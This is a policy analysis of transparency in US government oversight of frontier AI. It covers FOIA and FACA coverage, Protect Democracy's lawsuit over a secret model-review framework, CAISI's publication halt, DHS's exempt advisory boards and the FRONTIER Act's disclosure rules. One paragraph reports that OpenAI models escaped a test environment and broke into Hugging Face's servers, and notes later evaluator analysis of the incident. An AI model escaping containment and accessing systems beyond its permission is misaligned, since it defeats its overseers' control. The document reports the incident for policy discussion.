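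- Josh Becker, a California state senator, says the legislature was considering a bill on cybersecurity and model autonomy that might overlap with the federal framework. He says legislators cannot "harmonize with what [they] cannot see".
- Griff Bohm invests in companies that test and certify AI systems. He supports reviewing models before release, but says those companies cannot build products to a specification that nobody will show them.

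Protect Democracy chose these witnesses, and some of them would benefit from disclosure. Bohm's statement is still useful because it distinguishes the review from the secrecy around it. Protect Democracy takes a similar view in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), where it calls for rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the public cannot see how the government will decide which ones to approve.

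### Advisers and companies with money at stake

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on rules for reviewing their own products. Fortune reported that smaller labs objected to being left out. Being chosen as a trusted partner also has commercial value, because a business with early access to a better model can build on it before its competitors can. Rothrock says the list of partners reportedly has around 100 organizations. He does not know whether his competitors are on it, and he knows of no way to apply.

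Tom Chavez, a startup investor, goes further in his declaration, saying that a secret regime "structurally favors incumbents over new entrants" because young companies have no lobbyists to find out the rules. That seems right, although a published rule can also favor large companies if it is expensive to follow.

Protect Democracy also has a more serious worry, that donations could affect which AI companies get favorable treatment. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies give to his political causes. The request offers no evidence that a donation changed any decision about a model, but it argues that nobody outside can check while the criteria and the participants are secret. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, says in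 his declaration that his publication wanted to investigate whether access had favored insiders but lacked the basic information to do so.

The same concern underlies the lawsuits over the NSCAI and Project Meridian. FACA fits those cases because each involves a panel with named members. It probably does not cover the comments that individual companies made on the draft framework, so access to records of the model review depends mainly on FOIA.

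### Secrecy record by record

Supporters of full coverage accept that some material may need to be withheld. Protect Democracy left the classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds out of its request and asked for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", meaning the text of the framework, the terms, the participants and the process for granting access. According to Semafor, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from more than two dozen organizations from the left and right. In the letter, dated September 9, the signers urged Trump to publish the framework, while accepting that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

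The argument for deciding record by record what to withhold is that the files contain very different things. A benchmark question might show an attacker what to try. A list of trusted partners might reveal a developer's customers. A page explaining how a company requests a review probably does neither. If Congress exempted the whole program, officials could withhold all three without giving a reason for any of them.

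Protect Democracy adds that the government had already shown the framework to selected companies, so it could hardly be too sensitive for anyone outside government to read. This point is good but not decisive. Axios reported that the order called for the framework to include confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and sharing a document with companies that can promise to keep it secret is different from releasing it to the public. The sharing does weaken any claim that the text is purely internal.

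The complaint also compares the government with OpenAI, whose models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, using about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy argues that outside evaluators cannot tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, and so may duplicate or contradict federal requirements they have never seen.

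The comparison makes the government look bad, but OpenAI chose what to release, and no records law would have let anyone demand more. Supporters of full coverage want a right to records that does not depend on the goodwill of whoever holds them.

Staff losses are another reason to want a check on the testers. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the benchmarks, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. Outsiders cannot judge whether an agency in that condition is running classified tests well, though the tests may be excellent.

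### Protect Democracy's requests and suit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury Department. It asked for the text or terms of both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and for records identifying the companies involved in each and the legal authority for each. It also asked for expedited processing.

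The cyber director's office said on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for the search. The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request. The science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver the request another way, so the response period started over on August 25.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal trial court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and, by September 30, to release the records or justify withholding them. It gave three reasons for the hurry:

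- Congress was deciding whether to renew the liability protections behind GOLD EAGLE and had not seen how the program worked.
- Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the government would apply the hidden rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended.
- Researchers and companies were changing their safety practices after the Hugging Face incident, and could use the framework while they were doing it.

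The pace of model releases is the most convincing of these reasons because it does not depend on a single date in Congress. Protect Democracy also cited the NSCAI case, but that precedent offers only limited support. Judge McFadden refused to order immediate processing, though he later let EPIC's claim for faster processing go ahead.

The parties reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE participation terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

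The government replied on October 30, 84 days after the original request, and released nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the attached index, which lists each record and the grounds for withholding it. The agencies had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, and claimed that no part of any page could be separated and released.

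| Records withheld | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal and privileged) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a covered model, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

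The government's claim looks strongest for the 28 messages. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that the labs submitted for national security purposes, and customer lists are a common business secret. Withholding the draft order is also a fairly ordinary use of the fifth exemption, since the draft is unfinished and includes discussion with government lawyers. But it is the only record the government offered on the legal authority for the two programs. If the exemption holds, the public will learn only that the agencies discussed that authority before Trump signed the order.

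The government will find it harder to justify withholding the framework itself. An official reportedly treated it as unclassified on August 3, yet the government now says releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security". A judge would want to know who classified the text, and when. For the third exemption, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government and does not obviously cover rules that the government wrote.

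The fifth exemption protects deliberation before a decision, but the White House said the framework was complete, and its staff went over it with companies. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover finished documents. That may be its best argument under this exemption, though sharing the text with industry weakens it. No ruling on any of these claims had been reported by early December.

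The suit has still revealed that the framework is seven pages long and that labs gave the cyber director's office lists of their customers. It also revealed that officials were clearing named partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they began making these decisions before they had finished the rules for them. The index includes no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. The terms may not exist in writing, or another agency may hold them. Protect Democracy did not send requests to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, which both helped launch the program.

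With an outright exemption, the agencies could have refused the request without searching for the records or listing them. But 84 days is almost long enough for three consecutive 30-day reviews, and Protect Democracy still does not have the text.

### The halt in CAISSI's publications

Until this year, CAISI published some of its findings without anyone having to sue. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes what changed. In April, the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments.

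The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the halt on June 9, one week after Trump signed the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that the Journal cited anonymous officials, who said the center had been told to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. No other reason for the halt has emerged.

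Support for publishing the center's research extends beyond the administration's opponents. When Budd wrote to the White House on June 26, he supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers and companies build on it. He particularly valued the center's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

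In August, Democratic Senator Mark Warner and four colleagues wrote to six senior officials about the standards for judging a model's national security risk. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls those standards opaque. On August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for the specific justification for removing CAISI's leaders, taking down the documentation on testing agreements, and blocking the assessment reports (Khanna, 2026).

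Khanna also asked about the center's evaluations of Chinese models. Trump's own 2025 AI Action Plan had directed the center to study these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. According to press reports that Khanna cited, the latest evaluations no longer included such findings. He asked Lutnick to reply by September 1. In November, the White House still did not respond to specific questions about the center from the Associated Press, ABC News reported.

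The halt was narrower than most accounts suggest. On July 17, the center released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The key findings contain nothing about censorship, which fits Khanna's complaint. In July, the center and its British counterpart also published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

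Since Khanna's letter, the center has published a page on another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, which the company released on August 14. It has also published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. But NIST's list of the center's output shows no assessment of an American model since June. The center is again telling the public about the risks of Chinese models while publishing nothing comparable on the American models that the executive order was mainly written to deal with.

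### What a records law could compel

Anyone can test the halt with a FOIA request. The results would depend on what the center has already put in writing.

| What a requester might want | Could FOIA compel it? |
|---|---|
| Finished assessments of American models | Yes, if they exist, minus classified, confidential and other exempt parts |
| Testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft | Probably in part; details that the department once posted online would be hard to call secret |
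| The instruction to stop publishing | Possibly, if someone wrote it down; a final order is harder to withhold than the advice behind it |
| Censorship findings missing from reports on Chinese models | Possibly, if staff ran the tests |
| An explanation of the halt, or answers to Khanna's questions | No, unless an existing record contains them |
| A new test, or a report on tests that staff never wrote up | No |

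Records requests could realistically target finished but unpublished reports. The center completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it nine days later. If staff have finished similar reports on American models, those are agency records whether or not the White House wants them published. A requester could at least force the department to search for them and, in a lawsuit, to justify each one it withheld.

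Records of the center's informal reporting to the White House are harder to get. Emails that staff send from the Commerce Department stay in its files, but a phone call leaves no record to request unless someone takes notes. It is also unclear which White House office the staff report to. If it is the science office or the cyber director's office, Protect Democracy's suit suggests that requesters could seek records there under FOIA, because both offices processed the group's request under that law.

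Even if requesters won every FOIA case, the center would not have to resume publishing. FOIA does not require an agency to test a model, write up the results in terms an outsider can understand, or release them before the model reaches the public. An administration that wanted less scrutiny could comply with every request and have staff write less down. To get regular reports on American models, supporters of full coverage would need Congress to require CAISI to publish them by a deadline.

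## The case for exemption

Supporters of exemption would take a whole body outside FACA, and in some cases outside FOIA too, so that officials would not have to justify each closed meeting or withheld page. Few have argued for this at length in public. Their case appears mostly in the official notices that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used since 2006 to exempt a series of panels from FACA. One was the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies advised the department in 2024.

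### The Homeland Security power

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, lets the homeland security secretary set up any advisory committee the secretary thinks necessary and exempt it from FACA. The secretary does not have to find that openness would do harm, or even give a reason.

The conditions are procedural. The secretary must publish a notice in the *Federal Register* announcing the committee and identifying its purpose and members. The committee ends after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing. Each extension can last up to two years, and there is no limit on the number of extensions.

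The homeland security secretary has a lot of discretion for one official. To keep Project Meridian's panel outside FACA, the Pentagon has to argue that a contractor is running the study. If the homeland security secretary had set up the same panel, a short notice would probably have been enough to exempt it.

The power covers only FACA, however, so people can still request an exempt committee's records from DHS under FOIA. Only DHS has the power, so the commerce secretary could not use it for a panel advising CAISI. FACA does not cover CAISI's own staff, and only Congress could exempt the center from FOIA, as Parliament exempted ARIA from Britain's freedom of information act.

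### The argument for a blanket exemption

DHS left its exemption power unused for more than three years, partly out of respect for open government. In March 2006 it exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a forum for officials and the companies that run power grids, pipelines, banks and other critical infrastructure. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006) is still the fullest official argument for exemption. Private companies owned about 85% of this infrastructure, and government auditors had found them reluctant to share information about its weak points.

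The simplest argument for exemption is that some discussions are too sensitive to make public. The Homeland Security Advisory Council, which the notice quotes, warned that disclosure would give enemies information they could use "to most effectively attack" one system and cause failures in others. The same concern applies to an AI panel that asks how a new model might help someone attack a water plant, because the panel has to discuss how water plants fail. FACA lets a committee close that discussion, but the committee still has to announce the meeting and give written reasons for closing it. A series of closed meetings on one subject could show an adversary where to look. The argument is much weaker for subjects such as liability, which an AI panel might discuss in the same week. The NSCAI dealt with both sensitive and ordinary material by reviewing its classified annex in private and debating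 the rest of its final report in public.

DHS also objected to relying on FACA's exceptions case by case. It wrote that many people saw "a significant litigation risk" in them, and that talks with the Justice Department had reinforced this view. A company has to decide whether to describe a flaw before anyone knows whether a judge would uphold the decision to close the meeting. An exemption would let the company know in advance that the meeting can stay closed. The NSCAI's experience partly supports this argument, since eight months passed between EPIC's lawsuit and the ruling that FACA applied. But the commission could have avoided that uncertainty by complying with FACA from the start.

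This complaint is stronger for groups that do more than advise. DHS wanted CIPAC's members to share threat information, make plans and respond to emergencies. FACA does not cover this operational work, but DHS expected that policy advice "may emerge" along the way. Without an exemption, officials would have had to cut such conversations short or risk holding an unlawful committee meeting. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse where the government and companies deal with software flaws, could face the same problem. This is probably the strongest argument for exemption, though it supports exempting joint operations more than exempting panels that only advise.

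The third ground is delay. FACA's 15-day notice rule applies even to closed meetings, and DHS feared that it would prevent officials from calling companies together at short notice. AI policy can move faster than that. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive on two models. An agency can give less notice in exceptional circumstances, but a new panel would still need a charter before it could meet.

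But exempt bodies have been slow too. President Biden ordered DHS to create the AI board on October 30, 2023, and the department took almost six months to announce the members. The board first met on May 6, 2024, a week after its notice appeared in the *Federal Register*. If DHS had published a FACA meeting notice that same day, the board would have had to wait about eight days longer. Choosing the members evidently took far more time than the notice rule would have added.

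The last argument for exemption is that it encourages candor. According to FEMA's training page *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council*, the exemption allowed CIPAC's participants to engage in "frank or sensitive dialogue". Without an exemption, an executive might hold back because publicly admitting that a company's model had failed a safety test could lead to questions from investors and perhaps a lawsuit.

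Some supporters go further and claim that senior people would refuse to serve. The 2006 notice cites companies' worries about disclosure but names nobody who turned down a seat. On AI, there is good evidence against the claim. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on the exempt AI board in 2024 and then joined PCAST, which FACA covers, in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison also joined PCAST. Openness might still affect what such people say in meetings.

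### The AI Safety and Security Board

The AI board's job was to advise the homeland security secretary, then Alejandro Mayorkas, on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. According to DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), it could have up to 35 members, who served at the secretary's pleasure. Mayorkas chaired the board but had no vote.

Mayorkas exempted the board "in recognition of the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved". That reason appears twice in the notice, with no further explanation. In 2006, DHS had quoted auditors, a senator and two advisory councils to justify exempting CIPAC. By 2024 the explanation had become formulaic, and DHS had used very similar words for another board two years earlier.

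The notice also named no members, although the statute requires it to identify the committee's "membership". DHS described only the kinds of people who would serve. That may satisfy the statute, but the CIPAC notice had listed organizations in an appendix. DHS announced the AI board's 22 members in a press release instead, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a website about AI, reproduced in full:

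| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Technology companies (10) | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, IBM, Microsoft, Adobe, Alphabet, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and AMD |
| Other companies (3) | Heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman |
| Civil rights and civil liberties groups (3) | Heads of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
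| Research and AI testing (3) | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence |
| Public office (3) | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser |

The public learned about the first meeting from Mayorkas, who had chaired it. He spoke at a security conference in San Francisco the next day and gave reporters what The Record's *Mayorkas* calls a "high-level overview". According to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*, he said that members had treated civil rights as "part and parcel" of safety and that the board could help countries bring their AI rules closer together. This was more than the NSCAI disclosed about its early meetings. But Mayorkas decided what to pass on, and under the exemption the board did not have to release minutes that the public could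 check his account against.

The board's main product, a framework published jointly with DHS, came out on November 14, 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) explains that it sets out roles and responsibilities for groups such as cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, described it as voluntary and developed with industry leaders.

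The framework makes the official reason for the exemption look too broad. Some of the board's discussions may well have involved secrets, such as how a particular grid could fail. But the board was also dividing up safety duties among industries, including its own members', in a document written for the public. Outsiders could read the final document, but they had no right to see the drafts or to learn which duties a company had argued against.

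### Losing the duty of balance

The main public criticism of the board concerned its members. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, said that the developers of closed AI models had a large conflict of interest, because recommending against open-source models "for 'safety reasons'" would help their own businesses. Meta, then the leading American developer of models that anyone could download, had no seat on the board.

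The board was less one-sided than Thacker suggested, though his worry was reasonable. Nine of its 22 members did not work for companies, and three of those nine led groups that often criticize the technology industry. By comparison, every member of the commission in the Barr case was a current or former law enforcement official. If FACA had applied, a court would probably have found the AI board balanced enough.

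The Secretary had exempted the board from all of FACA, including the requirement of "fairly balanced" membership and the safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests, so nobody could ask a court to enforce them. DHS promised a "balanced membership" in its notice, but a later secretary could have replaced the civil rights leaders with executives, and those who lost their seats would have had no grounds to object under FACA.

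None of the four arguments for exemption justifies an unbalanced committee. A balanced committee can keep secrets as well as an unbalanced one, and choosing members with different views does not prevent a meeting at short notice. If anything, balance matters more in a closed meeting, because outsiders cannot hear the discussion and point out what the members have missed.

DHS wrote a narrower exemption for the Secret Service's Cyber Investigations Advisory Board, which discussed sensitive law enforcement matters (U.S. Secret Service, 2024). The secretary exempted the board from FACA's requirements on public notice, reporting and open meetings, but left the rest of the law in place. The same wording would have protected the AI board's discussions without removing the requirement for balanced membership.

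The AI board also had weaker safeguards against conflicts of interest than it could have had. Its members served as "representatives" of their companies or organizations, and DHS specified that they would not be special government employees, who are subject to the criminal law on conflicts of interest. That law generally does not apply to representatives. This arrangement is common on advisory committees and makes fairly clear whose views a member presents. But it leaves a balanced membership as the main protection against self-interested advice, and the exemption had removed the legal duty to balance the board.

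### An exempt board that published its findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows that an exempt body can still inform the public well. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create it in 2021 to investigate major cyber incidents, somewhat as accident investigators examine plane crashes. The board included officials from the Pentagon, the FBI and the NSA alongside experts from private companies.

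DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) explained that the secretary had exempted the board from FACA because its members would use sensitive material. DHS also promised to publish the board's advice "whenever possible", with redactions. Unlike the AI board's members, the cyber board's outside experts served as special government employees, and they could be required to sign nondisclosure agreements.

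The board largely kept the promise. In 2022 it published a report on a flaw in Log4j, open-source software that companies around the world used. Later reports covered the Lapsus$ hacking group and a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email. In the last of these, the board openly criticized Microsoft, whose security failures had let the hackers in.

The board was also frank about its own work. In a review of the Log4j inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) reported that it had too few staff and took nearly 136 days to finish a job for which Biden's order allowed 90. It missed that deadline even though its exemption spared it FACA's notice periods.

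The exemption did not secure full cooperation from companies either. More than 80 answered the board's questions, but some organizations withheld some or all of what it asked for. The board called Log4j an "easy" case because the flaw affected thousands of organizations and few of them were under investigation. It expected more resistance when an inquiry focused on one company, and asked Congress for limited subpoena power and the authority to promise confidentiality. The request for confidentiality authority suggests that closed meetings alone had not given companies all the protection they wanted.

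This model fits accident investigations well, because investigators need private interviews and the public mostly needs the findings. It fits general policy advice less well, because readers can check a report on a security failure against technical evidence but cannot easily tell from a finished policy document which options its authors dropped or who wanted them dropped.

Lawmakers now want a similar board for AI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the proposal in November, after a series of technology outages. If the board is placed in DHS, its supporters would be wise to put the duty to publish in the statute, because the original board published under a policy that any secretary could change.

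### Intelligence bodies and the Federal Reserve

FACA itself contains narrower versions of the case for exemption. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* sets out the exact conditions, which differ considerably from the Homeland Security power:

| Body the committee serves | When FACA does not apply | Required public notice of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency | Always, if the agency establishes or utilizes the committee | None |
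| Federal Reserve System | Always, if the system establishes or utilizes the committee | None |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | If the director determines that "for reasons of national security" the committee cannot comply with FACA | None |
| Department of Homeland Security | If the secretary sets up the committee under section 871 and chooses to exempt it | A notice of the committee's establishment, purpose and membership |

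When Congress added the provision for the intelligence director's office in 2010, it required a determination about the particular committee instead of copying the CIA's automatic exemption. The director must find that the committee "cannot comply", which is a stricter standard than finding that its work is sensitive. A panel on general AI standards could usually comply by closing the parts of its meetings that involve secrets, so the director would have trouble justifying an exemption for it. In practice, an outsider might never get to challenge the decision, because the director does not have to publish it and judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

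These exemptions would not automatically cover a panel advising the NSA on its tests of AI models, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. The intelligence director also could not easily exempt such a panel just by reading its advice. The exemption uses the word "utilized", which courts have read narrowly since *Public Citizen*, so the director's office would probably have to manage or control the panel. This narrow reading usually helps officials who want to keep a panel's work private, but here it would probably make that harder.

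### When officials choose less openness

DHS ended the AI board on March 7, 2025, just over ten months after its first meeting. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) covers the board, CIPAC, the Secret Service panel and five other groups. The department cited President Trump's order to reduce the federal bureaucracy and said ending the groups was in its best interest. It did not assess the AI board's work, and the notice appeared six days after the decision took effect.

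FACA would not have stopped officials from ending the board. They can usually end a committee that no statute requires, and the same notice ended both exempt committees and those subject to FACA. But FACA would have let outsiders read the board's minutes and working papers while it existed. After March 2025, they had to rely on FOIA requests and whatever the board had chosen to publish.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was not on the list because the administration had already dismissed its members in January. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a newsletter post hostile to Trump, points out that they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone and broadband networks. DHS had promised to publish the board's advice after it completed a review, which was little help to anyone who wanted to know what the members had learned so far.

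CIPAC's end gave supporters of exemption some evidence. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, infrastructure companies felt blindsided, and many lost access to threat intelligence and security support they had come to rely on. Companies clearly valued the forum, but it is harder to say how much they valued its exemption, because DHS did not replace CIPAC with an open version that they could have joined or avoided.

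CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived in July 2026 under a new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who also exempted it. DHS had noted in 2024 that its secretaries had exempted CIPAC from the beginning, although CyberScoop presented the exemption as a key difference between the two bodies.

The difference is in what DHS promises to do voluntarily. In 2006, it promised to open CIPAC's meetings where security allowed, though it expected to close many of them. ANCHOR-CI's council meetings are closed to the public, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and security professionals, although the department's cybersecurity agency must post an agenda for each one. Some of the new councils will deal with emerging threats that affect several industries, so DHS could easily use them to get advice on AI. The agendas would show outsiders which subjects the companies discussed with officials, but not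 what the companies recommended.

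## The case for different duties for different functions

A compromise between full coverage and full exemption would base the rules on the type of work rather than the body doing it. Outsiders who advise the government on AI policy would do so in public. Raw test results would stay confidential for a time. When a finding supports a government decision, such as restricting a model, the government would publish the finding in a form ordinary readers can use.

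Policy advice consists mostly of arguments, which outsiders can answer only if they hear them. Raw results from a test of hacking ability can include working attack instructions and unfixed software flaws. An attacker would learn more from them than a voter would, though much of the danger passes once the flaws are fixed. A decision to restrict a model affects people who had no part in the testing, such as the software company that lost access to two Anthropic models in June, and they can hardly contest the decision without knowing its basis.

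American law already does much of this. FACA opens most advice to the public, and FOIA's exemptions protect many test files. The main change would be to require testing offices to write up and publish their findings, which neither law does.

### Support for the idea

Few people have argued for the whole position as it applies to AI, but several have backed parts of it. Senator Budd supported the NSA's role in classified testing but also wanted CAISSI to publish what it could. Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that one of the most promising suggestions was to put independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate risks, report them and "ensure transparency". He wants a law to require this of all companies.

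The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, comes closest to working out this approach in detail. In an endorsement that Capitol Releases reproduced, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said the bill's outside evaluations would give "actual insight" into the labs and the models they use internally. Another supporter liked the bill's focus on audits and disclosure because it avoided micromanaging how companies develop models. Both endorsed a particular bill, so they may not agree that advice, tests and findings need separate rules.

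### Older bodies that divide their work

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts, has advised the government on nuclear reactor safety since the 1950s. It meets in public under FACA but closes the parts of meetings that deal with security or a company's proprietary data. The Atomic Energy Act also makes its reports on license applications public, except where classification prevents disclosure.

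In 2020, for example, the committee reviewed NuScale's design for a small reactor. Parts of the design were proprietary, but the committee still warned publicly that after some accidents, water low in boron, an element that slows the chain reaction, might flow back into the core. Readers could understand the danger without seeing the engineering details.

This is probably the best model for AI testing, because a company submits a secret design and a government decision follows. But a reactor company needs a license, while AI developers currently give CAISI access voluntarily. The committee's history also shows why the duties should be in a statute. In May 2025, President Trump ordered cuts to its staff and functions, but only down to the minimum its statute requires.

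The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines classified counterterrorism programs, and its statute requires it to publish its reports as fully as the protection of classified information allows. It is an agency with several Senate-confirmed members, so the Sunshine Act applies to its meetings and FACA does not.

In September 2023 the board published a report on Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Three members wanted a court to approve searches of that data for information about Americans. Two disagreed, and the public could read both views. A similar board could explain why it thought a classified AI test was sound, and publish any dissent. But a duty to publish reports is of little use without a quorum to adopt them, which the board lost in January 2025 when Trump removed its three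 Democratic members.

NIST's outside committee divided its June 2026 meeting in almost the opposite way to what the middle position would suggest. According to the Federal Register notice, the open sessions were to cover standards, cybersecurity and emerging technologies. The public could hear about these technical programs, but the discussion of which ones mattered most was closed. Partial closure therefore does not guarantee that policy advice will be public.

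Another tool is a published summary of a closed session. The Public Interest Declassification Board (2026), which advises on government secrecy, met privately online on June 17 and then posted a short account. The board named the seven members who attended and said they had mainly planned an open meeting for July 15. It also mentioned reviewing recent requests from Congress, but did not say what Congress had asked for. A summary like this shows that a meeting took place and roughly what it was about. An AI panel's summary would also need to include the panel's recommendations.

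### Delays, interests and outside review

Delayed release works best when something definite ends the delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI institute could use a similar limit for flaws that a model finds. A model's general ability to find flaws is harder to deal with, because if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, nobody can remove that ability from every copy. The institute might have to keep some test methods confidential for much longer, and it should have to give a new reason each time it extends the delay.

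Disclosure of conflicts of interest helps even when a meeting is closed, because readers of the advice can take the advisers' interests into account. It helps less when it leaves out the amounts, as with Matt Clifford's shareholdings in Britain, because readers of the register can't tell a small holding from a large one.

Someone outside the body can also review what it withholds. An inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, can read the body's files and report publicly on whether the secrecy was justified, without revealing what was withheld. A congressional committee can read a confidential annex and question the officials who wrote it. Both kinds of review depend on politics. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and a committee's majority usually controls its subpoenas. When Ro Khanna, his committee's senior minority member, sought CAISI's unpublished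 assessments, he could only write to the commerce secretary and ask for them.

### Disclosure in the 2026 bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The clauses described here come from the July text, so they show how Congress might divide disclosure duties but may differ from the version it votes on.

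The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts most of the duty to publish on companies. A developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model was deployed. The report would include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much the developer used outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

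The developer could redact text to protect trade secrets, its safety mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send an unredacted copy to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. If it first released the model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, it could delay the public report until the first ordinary release, but the under secretary would still get the report at the time of the confidential release.

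The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed private evaluator. The evaluator would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Within 30 days the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the most sensitive material could go in a confidential annex. The evaluator's lead official would have to certify that it had no conflicts of interest, and regulations would require evaluators to report their sources of funding.

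If the under secretary, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full report in private. The bill does not specify what happens if the under secretary concludes that the redaction was too broad, though a company that broke the duty to publish could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

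Journalists and researchers would have no such power. The July text also exempts the evaluators' reports and supporting materials from FOIA once the government has them, so a requester could not ask a judge to check the redactions either. The bill does not need this broad exemption to protect real secrets, because FOIA already exempts classified information and trade secrets. The exemption would take away the public's main way of finding out whether a company had removed more than it should.

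The bill leaves advice more open to the public, perhaps by accident. It provides for expert panels to advise the under secretary on granting and revoking evaluators' licenses, and it does not exempt the panels from FACA. Panels with outside members would probably have to meet in public.

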